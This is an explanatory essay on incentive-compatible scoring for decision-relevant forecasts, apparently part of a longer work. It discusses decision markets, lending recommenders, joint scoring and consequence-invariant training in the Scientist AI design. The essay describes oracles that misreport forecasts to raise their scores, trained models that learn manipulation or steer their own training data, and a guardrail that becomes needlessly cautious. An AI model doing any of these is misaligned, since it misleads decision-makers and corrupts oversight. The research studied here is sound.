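The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened. A forecast of 80% earns ln 0.8 = −0.22 if the event happens and ln 0.2 = −1.61 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the chance is p and reports r expects to earn

p ln r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r).

The slope of this expression is p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r), which is positive when r is below p and negative when r is above it. The honest report, r = p, is therefore better than any other. A scoring rule with this property is called strictly proper. The argument assumes that the forecaster receives a score whatever it reports.

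That assumption fails in an example from Othman and Sandholm's 2010 work on decision rules, which Hudson (2025) restates in *Joint Scoring Rules*. Action 1 succeeds half the time and action 2 a quarter of the time. The oracle knows both rates, and the decision-maker takes whichever action has the higher forecast.

| | Honest forecasts | One false forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for action 1 | 50% | 20% |
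| Forecast for action 2 | 25% | 25% |
| Action taken | 1 | 2 |
| True chance of success | 50% | 25% |
| Expected score | −0.693 | −0.562 |

An honest report scores ln 0.5 whatever happens. Understating action 1 raises the oracle's expected score to 0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75, but halves the decision-maker's chance of success.

Action 2 gives the oracle a higher score on average because its result is easier to predict. An honest forecaster scores lowest on a 50% event and highest on a certain one, whether that is a success or a failure. Checking the oracle's track record would not expose the problem, because the decision-maker repeatedly takes action 2, which succeeds 25% of the time, as the oracle forecast. The false forecast is never tested because it is about an action the decision-maker never takes.

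Hudson also gives a medical case, in which 90% of a certain type of patient die without extra care and 20% die with it. If an oracle reports both figures honestly, the hospital provides the care, and the log score averages −0.500. If it reports that more than 90% would die even with the care, the hospital withholds it, 90% die, and the score averages −0.325. (These figures show what the score rewards. Whether a trained system would act on the reward depends on its training.)

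### Decision markets

The problem first came up in markets. In a prediction market, traders revise a shared forecast, and each earns the difference between their forecast's score and the previous forecast's score. In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, which use the same method to make choices. An organization opens one market for each action, takes the action with the best final forecast, and cancels the other markets.

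*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows how a trader can exploit the cancellations. In its example, a company is choosing between solar and wind energy. The market puts the chance of profit at 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last trader agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only 1/3. If the trader corrects only the solar forecast, the company invests in wind, and the trader earns zero because they didn't improve the wind forecast.

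The trader can instead correct the solar forecast and also claim that wind has no chance. The company then invests in solar, and the trader earns 2/9 on average. The market uses the quadratic score, which is twice the probability given to the actual outcome minus the sum of the squared probabilities of all outcomes. The expected reward for a correction is the sum of the squared changes in the probabilities, here (1/3)² + (1/3)².

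A trader therefore has a different reason to mislead than a single oracle, which does best when the decision-maker takes an action whose outcome is predictable. The trader does best when the company takes the action that earlier traders were most wrong about.

### Loans that the forecaster can talk a lender into

Lenders in poor countries often ask people in a community which of their neighbours would repay. York, Dahleh and Parkes (2021), in *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment*, study how to pay these recommenders when a refused applicant produces no outcome to score.

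Suppose a lender makes a loan only if the recommender reports a repayment chance above 60%, and pays the quadratic score on each loan it makes. For a refused applicant it pays nothing. A recommender who believes the chance is 50% earns nothing by saying so. By reporting just over 60%, the same recommender gets the applicant a loan and expects to earn

0.5 × 1.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 − (0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.48.

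Even a recommender who is certain the applicant will default earns 0.28 by recommending the loan. This distortion is the opposite of the hospital's, because here the recommender gains by making an action happen.

The lender can fix this by paying 0.52 for any report at or below 60%. An honest recommender who believes the chance is exactly 60% would expect to earn the same amount from a loan, since 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. A recommender who believes the chance is p expects 0.28 + 0.4p from reporting just over 60%, which is less than 0.52 whenever p is below 0.6.

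The same fix fails if the cutoff is below 50%. With a cutoff of 30%, the payment for a refusal would be 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58. A recommender who believes the chance is 50% would expect 0.50 from an honest report, so they would do better to report 30%, and the lender would turn down an applicant it wanted. The expected score from an honest report is lowest at 50%, so anyone whose belief lies between 30% and 70% has an incentive to misreport in this way.

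York and colleagues solve this with a rule that Robert Winkler introduced in 1994, which moves the lowest point of the score to the lender's cutoff, c. For a report r above c, the recommender earns

- ln(r/c) / (−ln c) if the borrower repays;
- ln((1 − r)/(1 − c)) / (−ln c) if the borrower defaults.

The recommender's score is zero if the lender refuses the loan. Dividing by −ln c only sets the scale, so that a forecast of certain repayment scores 1 when the borrower repays.

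At r = c both payments are zero. As r rises above c, the expected payment changes at a rate proportional to (p − r)/(r(1 − r)), where p is the recommender's belief. If p is below c, this rate is negative for every report above c, so recommending the loan loses money on average. If p is above c, the expected payment rises until r = p and then falls, so the recommender earns the most on average by reporting p, and that amount is above zero. With a 60% cutoff, a recommender who believes 50% and reports 70% expects to lose 0.13, while one who believes and reports 80% expects to gain 0.18.

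This rule gets the lender the right decision from a single report, but a recommender who believes the chance of repayment is 50% can report 50%, 10% or zero and earn nothing in each case. The lender therefore cannot rely on any figure below the cutoff, for example to work out whom it could accept if its costs fell. The rule also doesn't expose honest mistakes that lead to a refusal.

Using several recommenders can restore the incentive to report carefully when an estimate is below the cutoff. Suppose the lender averages their reports, which they submit without seeing one another's. A recommender with a low opinion of an applicant knows that the other reports may be high enough to secure the loan anyway, in which case the low report is scored. York and colleagues prove that honesty is then strictly best, provided that the loan has some chance of going ahead even if any one recommender reports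 zero. With a 60% cutoff and equal weights, this takes at least three recommenders, because if one of two reports zero, the average can't exceed 50%.

The result also depends on the lender having enough money for every applicant who qualifies. In an example with one loan and two borrowers, a recommender expects 0.07 from reporting honestly but 0.17 from reporting zero for the first borrower, which diverts the loan to the second. For lenders with limited money, York and colleagues propose a different scheme that pays recommenders when borrowers repay and charges them for the effect of their reports on the loans that other recommenders favoured. Under either scheme, the lender still doesn't observe outcomes for applicants whom the group as a whole rejects.

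### Dividing the score by the chance of the action

A decision-maker who wants honest forecasts for every action can get them by choosing partly at random. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2011), in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, take any strictly proper score s and divide it by the probability of the action that the decision-maker ends up taking. If action a had probability d(a) and led to outcome y, a forecaster who reported r(a) for that action earns

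s(r(a), y) / d(a).

Let q(a, y) be the forecaster's true belief about the chance of outcome y after action a. Its expected score is

Σₐ d(a) × Σᵧ q(a, y) × s(r(a), y) / d(a) = Σₐ Σᵧ q(a, y) × s(r(a), y).

The weights are those of inverse-probability weighting, so the probabilities of the actions cancel in the forecaster's expected score. That score equals the total the forecaster would expect if the decision-maker could take every action and score every forecast. Each action contributes a strictly proper score, which only an honest forecast maximizes in expectation, so the forecaster maximizes the total by being honest about every action. The forecaster can still influence which action the decision-maker is likely to take, but doing so doesn't raise its expected score.

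In Othman and Sandholm's example, honest forecasts now score −0.693 for action 1 and −0.562 for action 2, a total of −1.255. Reporting 20% for action 1 scores 0.5 ln 0.2 + 0.5 ln 0.8 = −0.916 on that action and about −1.48 in total. The false report now scores worse than the honest one, whether the decision-maker takes the less promising action 10% of the time or 1%.

Chen, Kash and colleagues compare the decision-maker to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If students know that some questions are more likely to be marked, they will neglect the rest. The assistant can prevent this by giving every question some chance of being marked and dividing the mark by that chance.

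### Why every action needs some chance

The method fails if any d(a) is zero, and no other score can fix this. Suppose the decision-maker would never take action k after some final forecast, and two forecasters disagree only about what would happen under k. Both expect the same score from any given report, because k is never taken and its outcome is never observed. The same report is therefore best for both, but it cannot be honest for both, so the score does not strictly reward honesty.

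This proof applies to markets, where later traders can change the final forecast. There is a small exception for a single forecaster, whose own report determines the probability of each action. The decision-maker may rule out an action after certain exact forecasts, as long as there are forecasts arbitrarily close to each of them that give every action a chance. Chen, Kash and colleagues doubt that the exception has any practical use.

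Othman and Sandholm's earlier impossibility result concerns a decision-maker who always takes the action with the best forecast. As Hudson explains, no symmetric score can then guarantee that a single forecaster will reveal the best action. A symmetric score, such as the log score, treats all outcomes alike, so it doesn't reflect which outcome the decision-maker prefers. The lending rule avoids this result because it treats repayment and default differently, but it leaves the figures for refused applicants unreliable.

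The requirement that every action have some chance of being chosen is the overlap condition again, but here the decision-maker needs it to give the oracle an incentive to report honestly as well as to observe outcomes.

### What the randomness costs

The decision-maker sometimes has to take an action that looks bad. In Othman and Sandholm's example, taking the worse action 10% of the time only lowers the chance of success from 50% to 47.5%, but in other settings the worse action could kill a patient. The decision-maker also has to keep to the plan after seeing the forecasts, despite having every reason to skip the random draw and take the best action. Chen, Kash and colleagues give the example of a manager who must be prepared to hire the slower of two developers, and they concede that this is "simply not credible behavior".

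If the forecaster expects the decision-maker to override the random draw, the incentive to mislead can return. Suppose the decision-maker announces a 10% chance of taking the less promising action and divides each score by the announced probability of the action taken, but overrides most of the draws and takes the less promising action only 2% of the time. In Othman and Sandholm's example, honest forecasts then score −0.867, while the false report scores higher, at −0.796. The decision-maker therefore needs to know the real probabilities, including the effect of any later override. Hudson points out that people often do not know how likely they are to take each action.

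Small probabilities of choosing an action also lead to large payments. If the less promising action has a 10% chance of being chosen, and it is chosen and succeeds after an honest forecast of 25%, the score is ln 0.25 / 0.1, or about −13.9. With a 1% chance of being chosen, the score is about −139. Chen, Kash and colleagues prove that the decision-maker's possible loss has no limit if the probability of choosing any action can come arbitrarily close to zero.

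A fixed budget therefore sets a minimum amount of randomness. Suppose a decision-maker has $40 and could owe at most $2 on any action before dividing by that action's probability. To keep the payment within $40, every action needs at least a 5% chance. With two actions, the better one can have 95%. With 20 actions, each must have exactly 5%, so the forecasts no longer affect the decision.

Rare, large scores are also a noisy measure of how good a forecaster is. In the two-action example with honest forecasts, the score's standard deviation is about 2.1 if the worse action has a 10% chance of being taken and 7.3 if it has a 1% chance. Measuring the average score to within 0.2 would take roughly 420 decisions in the first case and 5,100 in the second. An organization that makes one major investment a year could never make that many decisions, and training a model this way would take far more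 data as the probabilities shrank.

The proof also assumes that the forecaster is risk-neutral, meaning it cares only about its average score. A forecaster that dislikes large losses could raise its 25% forecast for the rarely taken action to 30%. This lowers its average score by only 0.006 but improves its worst possible score from −13.9 to −12.0.

Finally, the forecaster must not care which action the decision-maker takes, apart from its effect on the score. *Contracting for Decision-Relevant Beliefs* (2026) considers a firm that asks an agent to forecast demand before deciding whether to expand. The firm will see demand either way, so no outcome is missing. But if the agent has a private preference about expanding, of a strength the firm doesn't know, a scheme that asks only for beliefs can't guarantee honesty unless the firm ignores the forecast when it decides. *The Behavioral Credibility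 Trilemma* (2026) finds a similar conflict for AI agents whose stated confidence determines whether they may proceed with a task. Every report is scored, but the agent also gains from approval. Dividing by the chance of an action would solve neither problem, because it only corrects for missing scores.

### Paying for results

A simpler approach is to give the forecaster a share in the result instead of rewarding accuracy. A consultant who owns 1% of a project's profit has no reason to recommend a predictable failure, and the decision-maker can always follow the recommendation instead of sometimes choosing at random.

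*Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, shows what else such a scheme can reveal. Suppose a share pays $1 if the project succeeds, and its price rises steadily from $0 to $1 as the adviser buys up to one full share, so that q shares cost q²/2 dollars in total. An adviser who recommends action 1, which has a 50% chance of success, buys until the price reaches $0.50. This gives the adviser half a share and an expected profit of 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.125 = $0.125. With action 2, which has a 25% chance, the adviser would buy a quarter of a share and expect a profit of about $0.03. The adviser therefore does best by recommending the better action, and the size of the purchase reveals how likely the adviser thinks that action is to succeed.

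Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that scoring an oracle this way can strictly reward honesty about which action is best and about its expected value to the decision-maker, but not about other features of the outcome, such as how much it might vary. Any extra reward for accuracy would again give the oracle a reason to favor predictable actions. In their example, the best action leads to one of several equally likely outcomes, and a bad action leads to a single known outcome. With ten possible outcomes, the quadratic score gives an honest oracle 0.1 for the best action and 1 for the bad one.

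The same limits apply to groups of experts. No expert may hold a position that pays off when the project fails, which rules out the short-selling that ordinary markets allow. The scheme also cannot pay experts in proportion to how much they change the decision-maker's mind, as a prediction market does.

Hudson objects that decision-makers often cannot specify their goals precisely enough to base a payment on them, and that an outcome might change what they want or their ability to report it. Decision-makers have to judge only the outcome that occurred, which may be easier than comparing forecasts that cover thousands of possible outcomes, and this partly answers the first objection. The second objection is more serious because a payment based on the decision-maker's satisfaction also rewards actions that satisfy them without achieving the intended result.

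Rewarding the adviser for results gives the decision-maker less information about rejected actions than any of the other approaches, because the adviser need not forecast what those actions would lead to. If the adviser sincerely but wrongly thinks an action is poor, nothing in the scheme will reveal the mistake.

### Setting forecasters against each other

Hudson's own proposal keeps the forecasts but changes each oracle's reward. Two or more oracles forecast the result of every action, and each receives its own score minus the average score of the others, so the rewards always add up to zero. If the decision-maker takes an action that is easy to predict, every oracle's score rises, and the subtraction cancels the gain.

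The decision-maker also needs a rule for disagreements. In one version, it believes the more favourable forecast for each action and takes the action that then looks best. The two-action example shows why this works:

- If both oracles are honest, the decision-maker takes action 1 and each earns zero.
- If one reports 20% for action 1, the decision-maker believes the other's 50% and takes action 1 anyway. The false report loses 0.223, and the honest oracle gains the same amount.
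- If both report 20%, the decision-maker takes action 2 and each earns zero. But either could now gain 0.223 by switching to the honest 50%, so the joint deception is unstable.

Hudson proves that whenever no oracle can improve its score by changing only its own report, the decision-maker takes the best action and the oracles' forecasts for that action are honest. Among symmetric scores, only zero-sum ones can achieve this, so developers are unlikely to arrive at one by accident.

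Oracles have only a weak incentive to forecast honestly for actions not taken, because a false forecast gains nothing but may also lose nothing. Large errors carry some risk, because a rival oracle can exploit them. Suppose one oracle gives action 2 a 1% chance when the true chance is 25%. Its rival could claim 51%, which would make the decision-maker take action 2, and gain about 0.46 on average because the first oracle's forecast would score much worse. If the first oracle had said 10%, the rival would lose on average by claiming 51%, so the error could persist.

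A decision-maker willing to randomize a little can do better. Hudson's 2024 preprint of *Joint Scoring Rules* shows that zero-sum scoring can strictly reward honesty about every action that has some chance of being taken, even if the decision-maker never takes actions it considers unacceptable. This removes the most troubling requirement of the 2011 method. But the forecasts that lead the decision-maker to rule out an action remain untested.

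The proofs assume that all the oracles know the same true probabilities. If they don't, a company can make the worse choice even when every oracle reports what it believes. Suppose one oracle knows that solar has a 1/3 chance of profit, the other mistakenly believes the chance is 2/3, and both correctly give wind a 2/5 chance. A company that believes the more favourable forecast for each action invests in solar, although wind is more likely to make a profit.

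Hudson tested the idea in a small simulation with eight actions, eight possible outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities. To make manipulation easy to learn, Hudson trained the models based on how their forecasts changed the decision as well as how accurate the forecasts were.

Models trained on an ordinary score became the most accurate about the actions the decision-maker took. Their accuracy across all actions rose, then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum scoring, both kinds of accuracy increased and the decision-maker's results kept improving. In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to manipulate. Zero-sum training with two slightly different forecasts from the same model reduced the manipulation faster and further than removing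 the reward for it.

The results support the claim that the competition removes the incentive, but they do not fully test the theory. The simulated decision-maker chose at random, with better-looking actions more likely, so every action had some chance of being chosen. Results were similar when only actions of above-median value could be chosen. In both cases the models received feedback on several actions, which an oracle advising someone who always takes the best action would not get. The competing forecasts also came from copies of one model, and copies may share blind spots.

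### Scoring against a stand-in for the outcome

In the last approach, the forecaster predicts something that the decision-maker will see whichever action it takes. In *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2023) describe a company choosing between two product lines that has its own imperfect evidence, such as a market test of one of them. Forecasters predict what that evidence will show. The company scores them against it and then takes the action that looks best.

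Suppose the test reads "good" two-thirds of the time for a product that would succeed and one-third of the time for one that would fail. If a product has a 50% chance of success, the test has a 50% chance of reading "good". If the product has a 25% chance of success, the test has about a 42% chance of reading "good". The company can therefore calculate the chance of success from an honest forecast of the test result. The choice of product affects neither the test nor the score, so the forecasters gain nothing by trying to influence that choice.

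A company without evidence of its own can get some from an adviser who receives a share of the profit, or from two people it rewards when their separate reports agree. These people must not collude with the forecasters or with each other. In simulations where simple learning agents forecast the company's signal, the decisions became about as good as those of a statistical model that had all the agents' information.

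Unlike the other approaches that avoid random choices, this one can check a forecast about an action that nobody takes, but only against the stand-in. If the market test underrates a certain kind of product, forecasters earn the most by predicting the low reading, and a company that doesn't know about the flaw will keep rejecting products that would have sold. It could discover the flaw only by launching some of them.

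## Training an oracle on the consequences of its advice

When a developer trains an oracle on its scores, each score changes the model. In Othman and Sandholm's example, a false forecast earned a better average score than honest ones, so training for a higher score would favour the false forecast if the model ever produced it. More slowly, an oracle's advice can also shape what later models learn, even if nobody scores it for doing so, because the outcomes that follow its answers enter their training data.

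Suppose a hospital asks an oracle each morning which patients will get worse, and nurses watch those it rates as high-risk more closely. The developer could update the model every day as results arrive. Or the developer could freeze the records, fully train a model on them, deploy it, and save the new results for the next model. A third option is to train only on outcomes that no answer could have affected, such as those of patients treated before the hospital had the oracle.

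| Arrangement | Can a training run reward a model for the effects of its answers? | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Updating as outcomes arrive | Yes | Training can favour answers that change outcomes or change which cases the model sees |
| A fixed dataset for each run, with outcomes from earlier deployments | No, if deployment results also play no part in choosing between models | Earlier answers helped decide which outcomes are in the dataset |
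| Only outcomes that no answer could affect | No | The data say nothing about what happens when people follow the advice |

### Forecasters trained on resolved questions

Since 2025, researchers have trained language models on thousands of questions about real events. The model gives a probability, and a proper scoring rule, often the Brier score, determines its reward.

Most of these projects used events that had already happened, so the model's answers could not have affected them. *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025) combined resolved outcomes with self-play, in which the model learns from its own attempts. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) used about 10,000 real questions and 90,000 synthetic ones. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) hid all information dated after the forecast and improved a model's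 Brier score by 27%. In *Do Your Own Research* (2026), the model searched the web for its own evidence, using only material published before each question's cut-off. After training on more than 2,100 questions from the betting site Polymarket, a small open model matched Claude Opus 4.5 at about 5% of the cost.

In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) updated their models live. At 8 p.m. each day, the system gave a model 500 questions due to resolve the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas would be 84–85°F. The model searched the web and made its forecasts. At 8:30 p.m. the next day, the system looked up the outcomes, calculated the rewards and updated the model. Over eight days, three small open models generally became more accurate and better calibrated.

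On average, 35.65% of the questions had no outcome that the system could retrieve on time. Some websites published late, and some events were postponed or cancelled. Han and colleagues dropped these questions from training, which they acknowledge wastes useful data because some of the outcomes would have appeared later.

Dropping unresolved questions can also bias the data. Suppose a question asks whether a company will publish its results tomorrow. If it does, there is a page to find, but if it delays, there may not be. Dropping the unresolved questions would then remove mostly "no" answers, and the model would learn that companies nearly always publish on time. The possible error is large. If 40% of the questions with retrievable outcomes resolved "yes", the rate for all the questions could be anywhere from 26% to 61%.

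Unasked questions are a smaller problem for public events. FutureWorld kept 500 of roughly 2,050 usable questions a day, chosen to balance topics and avoid near-duplicates. If it left out a question about the temperature in Dallas, a developer could still look up the answer later. The system's filters matter more, because they removed questions that public evidence could not settle and questions with sensitive or harmful content. A forecaster trained this way may therefore have few examples of the private or harmful events that a safety system would need to predict.

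The source of the questions also affects the sample. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) notes that questions from prediction markets are a biased selection, and generates its own from daily news. News-based questions cover more topics but probably favour events that happened, since newspapers seldom report that something didn't happen.

A conditional question such as "If the central bank cuts interest rates in March, will unemployment fall by June?" cannot be resolved if the bank leaves rates alone. FutureWorld trained on plain yes-or-no questions, but its rule for unresolved ones would presumably discard this one too. The loss is ordinary missing data if the bank never saw the forecast. But if the forecast helped persuade the bank not to cut rates, it also helped prevent its own scoring, as can happen in a decision market.

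### Hidden incentives to shift the data

FutureWorld's separate benchmark includes a question about which words Google will use on its next earnings call. Unlike a forecast of the weather in Dallas, a published forecast of those words could change the outcome if the speakers read it. Live training on questions like this could reward a model for influencing what it predicts.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied when training leads a model to improve its performance by influencing what it has to predict. For example, a news recommender judged on how well it predicts clicks can do better by predicting more accurately, or by changing its audience until the clicks are easier to predict. They call the incentive to change the audience hidden if the training method would not lead the model to act on it. Switching to another training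 method can expose a hidden incentive even if the performance measure stays the same.

The team built two small tests. In the first, a model predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best prediction for both is zero. But if the model makes a bad prediction for the second number, by guessing more than 0.5, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round and therefore easier to predict.

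In the second test, the model plays a game against its own previous move. Defecting instead of cooperating gains half a point in the current round and loses a full point in the next. The training counts only the current round, so a model trained as intended should defect.

Models trained with ordinary methods almost always passed, but many failed under population-based training, which trains several models side by side and repeatedly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. A model that had made its own future data easier looked better in these comparisons, so the procedure copied it. Q-learning, a simple method, also failed without a population in three of five runs, where it ended up cooperating 80–90% of the time because its current move was correlated with its previous one.

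Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news recommender whose users could change in two ways, matching the outcome and observation conditions. Users grew more interested in the topics they were shown, which changed the value of the labels. They also used the service more or less depending on whether they liked the top article, which changed which labels existed. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also sped up both changes and shifted users' interests further overall. The extra shift appeared only in models that were more than 60% accurate.

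One remedy is to rotate the models between copies of the environment, so that any benefit from changing the data goes to a different model. This worked well in the two small tests but not in the recommender.

The researchers built the opportunity to influence users into these simulations, so the results do not show how often real systems would exploit one, but they do show that a developer cannot establish safety by inspecting the loss function alone. Any process that compares models on live results can act like the outer loop of population-based training, even if it is only a manager keeping the version with the best weekly figures.

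### Learning processes that an agent can bias

A system can also bias what it learns by choosing where its evidence comes from. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses agents that learn their goal while pursuing it. In its example, a child asks one parent which career to aim for and accepts the answer. Banking is the easier career, so a child who aims for it gets a reward of 10, compared with 1 for a child who aims to be a doctor.

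The parents' answers determine how far the child can bias the process:

- If the parents are sure to agree, asking either one simply reveals a fact. Armstrong and colleagues call this process uninfluenceable.
- If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can pick a career by picking a parent. This process is riggable.
- If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the chance of "banker" is 50% whichever parent the child asks. The process is unriggable, because the child cannot push the average either way. But the child still influences the result, since the choice of parent settles the career whenever the parents would have disagreed.

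A riggable process can make it worthwhile to give up some reward to get a particular answer. Suppose asking the mother reduces the child's reward by 2 under either career goal, while asking the father doesn't reduce it. The child still does better by asking the mother, because this leads to a reward of 8 instead of 1.

An agent can still manipulate an unriggable process. In another example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin flip decides whether an agent will play chess as white or black, and its goal is for that side to win. Before the flip, the agent can arrange for its goal to be a win for the other side instead. Each goal still has a 50% chance, so the process remains unriggable, but the agent can succeed by losing on purpose, which is much easier than winning.

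An oracle could bias its own training labels if it helped choose who labels its cases. Suppose two doctors review disputed scans, and one diagnoses cancer more readily than the other. If the oracle could send each scan to the doctor more likely to agree with it, it would collect labels that confirmed its forecasts. The hospital can prevent this by assigning scans to doctors at random.

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes hiding a random few of an oracle's answers from everyone and rewarding the oracle only for those. This keeps an answer from influencing its own label, because an answer gets a label only when nobody reads it. A question about whether a treatment works therefore gets a label only if doctors try the treatment without seeing the forecast.

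### Consequence-invariant training

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) uses the second arrangement, in which each run has a fixed dataset. It describes Scientist AI, a design from the AI safety organisation LawZero. The design's central part, the Predictor, takes a statement such as "it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and returns the probability that it is true. The paper sets out requirements for such a system and a mathematical argument for its safety.

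LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the danger with a footballer who wants to predict a World Cup match accurately. He could predict that his own team will lose and then throw the game. To avoid this problem, LawZero proposes consequence-invariant training, in which no signal rewards or selects a model for the effects of deploying its answers.

The ban covers the training objective, the rule for updating the model, and the choice of which saved version to keep. None of these may favour a Predictor because of the effects its answers had, are likely to have, or would ideally have. For example, a developer may not deploy several versions and keep the one with the lowest error on the events that followed. The Predictor can still learn to forecast the consequences of its answers if someone asks about them, because the ban applies only to rewarding it for those consequences.

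The training target is a Bayesian posterior, which combines initial beliefs with evidence. If P₀ is the prior and Dₙ a fixed dataset of n records, the correct answer to a question y in context x is

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ).

The training loss is zero only if the Predictor gives this answer to every question. The formula includes nothing that happens after deployment. If the developers later observe what followed the Predictor's answers, they may add those observations to a larger dataset, but only for a future training run.

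Bengio and colleagues conclude that steering data collection does not lower a Predictor's loss within a run. Suppose two candidate Predictors give equally good answers on the fixed dataset, but deploying one of them would lead people to collect data that is easier to predict. Both have the same loss, because the loss does not include data collected later. In Krueger and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the models that had made their own data easier to predict were still being compared with other models when that data arrived.

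The paper also gives a formal test based on symmetry. In its example, a number goes up or down by one at each step, and the chance of a rise equals the forecast that the system releases, provided the forecast is between 25% and 75%. Every forecast in that range is then correct, so accuracy alone does not determine which one the system releases, and a system with a goal could use its forecasts to move the number towards 10. A consequence-invariant Predictor must treat up and down as mirror images. If it forecasts a 60% chance of a rise when the number is 3, it must forecast 40% when the number is −3. It therefore cannot pull the number towards 10 from both sides. It could still pull the number towards 0, because that behaviour is its own mirror image. A partly trained model will make lopsided errors, so the paper requires the training process to be symmetric, but not every model along the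 way.

Even without a reward for causing harm, training could produce a harmful Predictor by accident. The paper bounds this probability by multiplying the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of loss before training by the most that training can multiply that share. If one Predictor in a million were dangerous and training multiplied the share by at most 100, the probability would be at most 1 in 10,000. Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers should be small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, but acknowledge that neither can be calculated directly in practice.

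The ban is also harder to follow between training runs than within one. Under the paper's definition, deployment outcomes must not shape the selection of future Predictors. But companies normally continue the products that did well with customers and drop the rest. A developer that designed its next model this way would be selecting for the effects of deployment, even if every run used a fixed dataset.

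### Why a record exists

Freezing the dataset removes the reward for steering but does not make the data representative. If an earlier model's advice stopped certain outcomes from being observed, the frozen dataset will not contain them.

The paper partly addresses this by requiring the data to be informative. As the dataset grows, it must reveal as much about how the world works as all the observable facts could. But this requirement is weaker than it sounds, because a fact counts as directly observable only if it has some chance of entering the dataset. The results of actions that a system never allows may not count, in which case a dataset could meet the requirement without containing any of them.

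Bengio and colleagues also assume that nobody has chosen the records to make an honest Predictor's answers cause a particular effect. Their analysis excludes this kind of attack, which they think would be difficult and unlikely to happen by accident. It also excludes harm from honest mistakes caused by a lack of data.

The design lets a learner reason about how its data came to exist. For each record i, a selection variable Xᵢ identifies which statement was recorded. The learner therefore uses as evidence both that the statement is true and that it was the one recorded.

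Suppose a dataset contains ten trials of a drug, and all ten succeeded. One explanation is that the drug works 90% of the time and researchers publish every trial. Another is that it works 50% of the time and they publish only successes. The learner initially assigns the two explanations equal probability.

| | Works 90% of the time, all trials published | Works 50% of the time, only successes published |
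|---|---|---|
| Chance of ten successes, ignoring selection | 35% | 0.1% |
| Chance that ten published trials are all successes | 35% | 100% |

A learner that ignores selection will assign a probability of more than 99% to the drug working 90% of the time. One that accounts for selection will assign the second explanation a probability of about 74%.

The same reasoning applies to an oracle's past advice. The paper labels each released prediction with the dataset it was based on, so a learner can treat an earlier model's answer as a possible cause of a later record. For example, it could recognise that a hospital has few test results for certain patients because an earlier model advised against testing them.

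But understanding why outcomes are missing does not reveal what they were. A Bayesian learner with only the loan officer's records still could not determine how well the officer had chosen, so its answer would depend on the prior. In the paper, the causal models describe facts about the world, not how people choose which facts to record, so any link between the facts and those choices also has to come from the prior.

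### A guardrail that nothing corrects

Scientist AI includes a guardrail that can withhold the Predictor's answers. The guardrail estimates the chance of a harmful event with and without releasing the answer, and converts both chances to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). If releasing the answer raises the log-odds by more than a set threshold, the system returns "noprediction". The same kind of guardrail can check an AI agent's proposed actions.

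An honest guardrail with no incentive to mislead could stay wrong about the actions it blocks. This is an inference from how the rule works, and Bengio and colleagues do not report it as a result. Suppose the chance of harm is 0.05% if the agent does nothing, and the threshold is an increase of 2 in the log-odds of harm. The guardrail rates 1,000 actions as 5% likely to cause harm, an increase of 4.7, so it blocks them all. The real chance is 0.1%, an increase of only 0.7, so it should have allowed them. Allowing all 1,000 would have led to about one harmful event instead of the 50 it predicted. But blocked actions produce no outcomes, so the next dataset contains nothing that directly contradicts the 5% estimate. The lender that stopped lending to a group after ten loans had the same problem.

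The opposite mistake gets corrected, but only after it causes harm. Suppose the guardrail rates each of another 1,000 actions as 0.1% likely to cause harm when the real chance is 5%. It allows them, and typically about two of the first 40 cause harm. If the estimate were right, the chance of two or more harmful actions in 40 would be less than 0.1%, so the developers have good reason to raise the estimate.

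A guardrail that learns only from these outcomes will therefore tend to become more cautious over time. The paper's safety result does not cover this, because it defines a Predictor as dangerous only if its answers cause more harm than withholding them would. Bengio and colleagues say their framework assumes that withholding is the conservative choice. Excessive caution could itself cause harm if the blocked actions included medical warnings or security fixes.

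A later Predictor might still correct the error by learning from similar actions that the guardrail allowed. The paper's design encourages this by requiring the Predictor to use the same causal mechanisms for past and future events. How well this would work depends on how closely the blocked actions resemble the allowed ones.

*Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in a system designed to save computing power. A model that uses little compute estimates the usefulness of each possible task, such as a training problem or a call to a software tool. A second model, which uses more compute, carries out only the tasks that score above a threshold, and the results train the first model. If the first model wrongly gives a useful task a low score, the second model never carries it out and the score never changes.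 The paper says that this gate "censors" its own training data, and identifies this as the selective labels problem.

Choosing more randomly among the tasks above the threshold does not help, because those below it still have no chance of selection. Wang and colleagues propose two alternatives: occasionally choosing from all the tasks regardless of score, or carrying out a random sample of the rejected tasks at a known rate. Either one allows inverse-probability weighting or a doubly robust estimate. It is an open question how large the sample must be when both the model and the tasks keep changing, and Wang and colleagues consider this the part of the framework most in need of theory.

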